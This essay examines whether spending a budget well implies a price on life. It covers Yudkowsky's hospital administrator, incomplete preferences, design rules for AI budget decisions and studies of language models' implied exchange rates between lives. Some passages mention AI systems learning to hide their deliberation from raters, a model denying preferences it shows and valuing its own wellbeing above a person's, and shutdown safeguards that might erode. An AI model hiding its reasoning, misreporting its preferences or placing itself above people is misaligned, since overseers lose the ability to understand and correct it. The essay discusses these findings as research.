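Eliezer Yudkowsky used Robert's dilemma to argue that anyone who spends a budget well must act as though lives had a price. In his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Robert has $100,000,000 and a long list of ways to spend it, including these three.

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
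| Training nurses in hygiene for central lines | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,300 |
| Johnny's liver | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Yudkowsky assumes that Robert cares only about how many lives he saves, counts every life equally and has no interest in money for its own sake. He also assumes that nobody could save more people by spending the same money differently.

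Suppose Robert buys the liver when the hospital could still use ten more dialysis machines. The machines would also cost $1,000,000 but would save 30 people, so buying them instead would save 29 more lives. If Robert were spending the money to save as many lives as possible, he would not have bought the liver. The same reasoning applies to every option on the list, so everything he funds must save lives at least as cheaply as everything he turns down.

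The administrator's choices therefore imply a price per life, which separates the options he funds from those he rejects. If an option saves L lives and costs c dollars, he funds it when L/c is above a cutoff, and the implied price is 1 divided by the cutoff. At a price of $500,000 per life, he funds the training and the machines but not Johnny's liver transplant.

The price depends on the budget and the list of options. With more money, Robert would also fund less efficient options, so the price would rise even though nobody's life had become more valuable. The price also may not be a single number. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between, then any price between those two figures fits his choices equally well.

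The rule is exact only if the options are small or divisible. Yudkowsky gives the example of an option that would save 100,000 people for $200,000,000, which is a bargain at $2,000 each but costs twice the whole budget. The rule can also fail for large options that Robert can afford. Suppose he has $1,000,000 left and can save six people for $600,000, or four people for $500,000 with each of two other options. He saves the most people, eight, by buying both $500,000 options, although the option he rejects costs less per life, so no single price per life fits his choices. Yudkowsky accepts that large items make the rule less neat, and says in a footnote that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments, not proofs. The rule should still be close to right for a hospital that makes thousands of small purchases.

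A version of the argument works even if Robert doesn't value all lives equally. Suppose he gives up saving eight old people to save two children in one department, and twice gives up saving a child to save two old people in another. Overall, he has saved four fewer old people and no more children. To avoid this waste, he needs to use the same exchange rate between children and old people in every department, whatever that rate is. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who gets as much as possible of what they want must act as though they had put consistent relative values on everything they want.

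### What the argument leaves standing

The participants in the original experiment did not get this arithmetic wrong, because the story Tetlock and colleagues gave them mentioned no other patients. Yudkowsky sets aside the higher salaries in the story, since a hospital that pays more for a talented doctor mostly just takes the doctor from another hospital.

Adding 30 dialysis patients to the story makes Robert's choice tragic instead of taboo. Someone who always puts life before money can buy the dialysis machines and let Johnny die without breaking that rule. According to the sacred-value-protection model, observers should then think better of Robert for agonising over the decision.

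The argument also doesn't refute people who object to comparing lives with money. Robert's implied price is an opportunity cost: what else the money could have done for patients. Yudkowsky points out that Robert may never let himself think of a figure, and may just rearrange his purchases until he can't find a way to save more people. An auditor could work out the price from the hospital's accounts even though Robert had only compared lives with lives.

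The administrator still has to look at the list. If he buys the liver because nobody should count the cost of a child's life, he saves 29 fewer people than he could have. His choice also still implies prices, since he has paid $1,000,000 to save Johnny and refused to pay about $33,300 to save a dialysis patient. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks respect for life means ignoring costs.

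The argument is weaker for trades between lives and other goods, because Yudkowsky's Robert cares only about lives. Real hospitals also pay for pain relief, privacy and decent food. To show that lives must have an exchange rate with those goods too, Yudkowsky needs his wider conclusion about consistent values for everything a person wants.

### Agents that decline to rank

That wider conclusion assumes completeness, which means that a person faced with any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People who think two goods are incommensurable do not satisfy this assumption. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) explain in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that the standard theory treats such people as irrational and has no advice for them, even though incomplete preferences are common in everyday life. They argue for revising the theory.

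A gap in someone's preferences differs from indifference because slightly improving one option may still not make them prefer it, as in Raz's example of the choice between a legal and a musical career.

The usual argument for completeness is that gaps in preferences leave people open to self-defeating choices. Suppose Robert can't rank a hospice programme for 200 dying patients against a dialysis machine. He plans to fund the programme, but someone offers him the machine instead, and he accepts because he has no preference. He is then offered a hospice programme for only 190 patients in exchange for the machine. He can't rank those two either, so he may accept again. If he does, he ends up with a hospice programme that serves ten fewer patients than the one he first planned to fund.

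Critics reply that Robert can avoid this with a policy of never accepting anything worse than an option he has already turned down. Having given up the programme for 200 patients, he refuses the one for 190 and keeps the machine. This doesn't go against his preferences, because he never preferred the smaller programme to the machine. The policy protects him as long as his preferences are transitive (if he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C), he knows which offers are coming and he can plan ahead.

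The standard theorems don't rule this policy out. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem assumes completeness, and so does Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument for expected utility. But the objection doesn't affect Robert's original problem, because someone who cares only about the number of lives saved can rank any two plans by counting.

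*Why Not Subagents?* counters that agents with gaps in their preferences would do better to fill them. In its example, two friends share a pizza and either can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. They could agree in advance that each will give up his veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they would have anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits them both. Similarly, an agent with incomplete preferences could gain by committing to a complete ranking.

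The essay acknowledges several weak points. The friends need to agree about which offers are likely, and they look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. If they also looked ahead when trading, they might accept a topping they like less, such as mushroom, hoping to swap it for sausage, which they both like best. The argument would then have to use each topping's trading value, which can change over time.

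Such an agreement would also require more of someone with a sacred value. Robert would have to commit to giving up some lives for comfort in return for gains elsewhere, which is the kind of trade he refuses to consider. The counter-reply gives agents a reason to fill the gaps in their preferences that they don't mind filling, but it doesn't show that keeping the other gaps is self-defeating. The dispute matters in practice because Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that let people shut them down. If advanced systems tended to fill the gaps, the safeguard might not last.

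### Three ways to write the value down

An AI system helping Robert with his budget would need the value of life in a form it could act on. Suppose his list also includes $5,000,000 for better meals, which are worth about that much to patients, and $5,000,000 for a ventilation upgrade that would reduce the expected number of deaths by one in a million. Three possible rules lead to different choices.

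| Rule | Liver or ten dialysis machines | Ventilation or meals |
|---|---|---|
| Finite weight: a life counts as much as $10,000,000 of other benefits | Machines | Meals |
| Lexical priority: any gain in expected lives comes first | Machines | Ventilation |
| Fixed limit: never refuse a life-saving transplant because of its cost | Liver | No answer |

With a finite weight of $10,000,000 per life, the system values the ventilation upgrade at $10 and buys the meals. The size of the weight affects choices between lives and other things, but not choices between ways of saving lives, so the system picks the machines over Johnny at any weight. At $10,000,000 per life, a comfort worth $11 to each of a million patients outweighs one death. A designer who found that intolerable could raise the weight to $10 trillion, but the system would then value the ventilation upgrade at $10,000,000 and buy it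 instead of the meals.

Under lexical priority, the system never pays for better meals while it can use the money to reduce anyone's risk of death even slightly. Hospitals can nearly always find another way to reduce someone's risk. A designer could tell the system to ignore risks below one in a million, but it would then ignore a risk of one in two million to each of ten million patients, which would kill about five of them.

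Lexical priority is extreme but coherent. It ranks every pair of options and its preferences never form a cycle, so no series of trades can exploit a system that follows it. It violates a different assumption of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, called continuity, which requires that some small enough risk of a terrible outcome be worth taking for an ordinary gain. A system that follows lexical priority can also have an implied price. Yudkowsky's Robert cares only about lives, and his choices still fit a price per life.

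The fixed limit in the table saves Johnny, but 30 other people die as a result. It could also become impossible to follow, since transplants for 101 children at $1,000,000 each would exceed the whole budget. A limit on what the system does to people works better. For example, the system can always obey a rule against killing one patient to free up money for others, because it can do nothing. But the designer would have to word the rule carefully, because every operation carries some risk of death, and the system would still need another rule for the rest of the budget.

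The most workable approach is probably to set a few limits on actions and give everything else a finite weight. Anthropic does something similar in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, which sets "hard constraints" on some especially high-stakes behaviours that Claude should never engage in. Anthropic sees such rules as more predictable, transparent and testable, but warns that they can work badly in unforeseen situations or when a model follows them too rigidly. For most other decisions, it explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgment rather than numerical weights, so any price the model puts on a life would show up only in its choices.

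### What human ratings would teach

Training an AI system on human approval, instead of writing a rule for it, could reward the system for hiding its deliberation. In the hospital experiment, participants thought less of Robert when he saved Johnny after long thought than when he saved him quickly. If people rated an AI system in the same way and could see its reasoning, it would earn more approval for the same rescue by not considering the cost, or by hiding that it had. This is an inference from judgments of a fictional administrator, and Tetlock and colleagues did not study AI systems.

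The incentive would change with the type of decision. Participants preferred Robert to take his time when he had to choose between two boys, so a system might learn to appear to deliberate at length. When he let Johnny die to save money, the original experiment and the replication got different results on whether long deliberation made him look worse.

The effect might also be small, since speed mattered little in the later tests and affected judgments of the decision itself least. Designers could therefore reduce the problem by asking raters whether the decision was right rather than what they think of the system that made it. They could also keep raters from seeing or scoring the system's reasoning, so the system would gain nothing by hiding it.

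### Exchange rates in language models

Researchers have also tried to measure how much AI systems already value lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, allowing them to answer only "A" or "B". They then looked for utilities, or numerical scores, that would explain the answers. These scores fit the answers of more capable models better, and the largest models' preferences formed cycles, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, less than 1% of the time.

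To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives and fitted a utility curve for each country, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. They then found the numbers of lives in two countries that had equal utility. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

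The formula can turn a slight preference into a large ratio. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. When a model's preferences depend only weakly on the number of lives, a is small, so even a small difference in b produces a large exchange rate. The ten-to-one figure may therefore partly reflect insensitivity to the number of lives.

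The answer format matters too. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o compared the same countries on a scale that included "No preference" and chose that option for every pair. When the researchers removed the option, it favoured some countries over others. The neutral answers may be only what OpenAI trained the model to give, so they don't prove that it values all lives equally. But a forced choice can't distinguish a real preference from a tie or a refusal to compare. Training a system on forced choices would lose the same distinction and make a sacred value look like a very high price.

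*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that these are also stated preferences, because the models were answering questions about imaginary outcomes. It cites 2026 work by Yamin and colleagues that examined models' revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence.

The exchange rates also change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad ranking of outcomes barely changed, but for the median pair of outcomes the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. A hospital with that much variation might pay up to $945,000 to save a life in one department and up to $500,000 in another, and it could save more people by moving money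 from the first to the second.

Some models may not have a stable ranking from which to calculate a price. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of choices for each model. In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers loosely fitted a single ranking, meaning that the model chose the higher-ranked violation at least half the time. Only 8 sets met a stricter standard of 90%. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the loose standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict one in 6.

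Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or whether the answers fitted one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. These averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers from both orders, so averaging could have produced some of the consistency they found. Wasson and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning first, and models that reason before answering might rank the violations more consistently.
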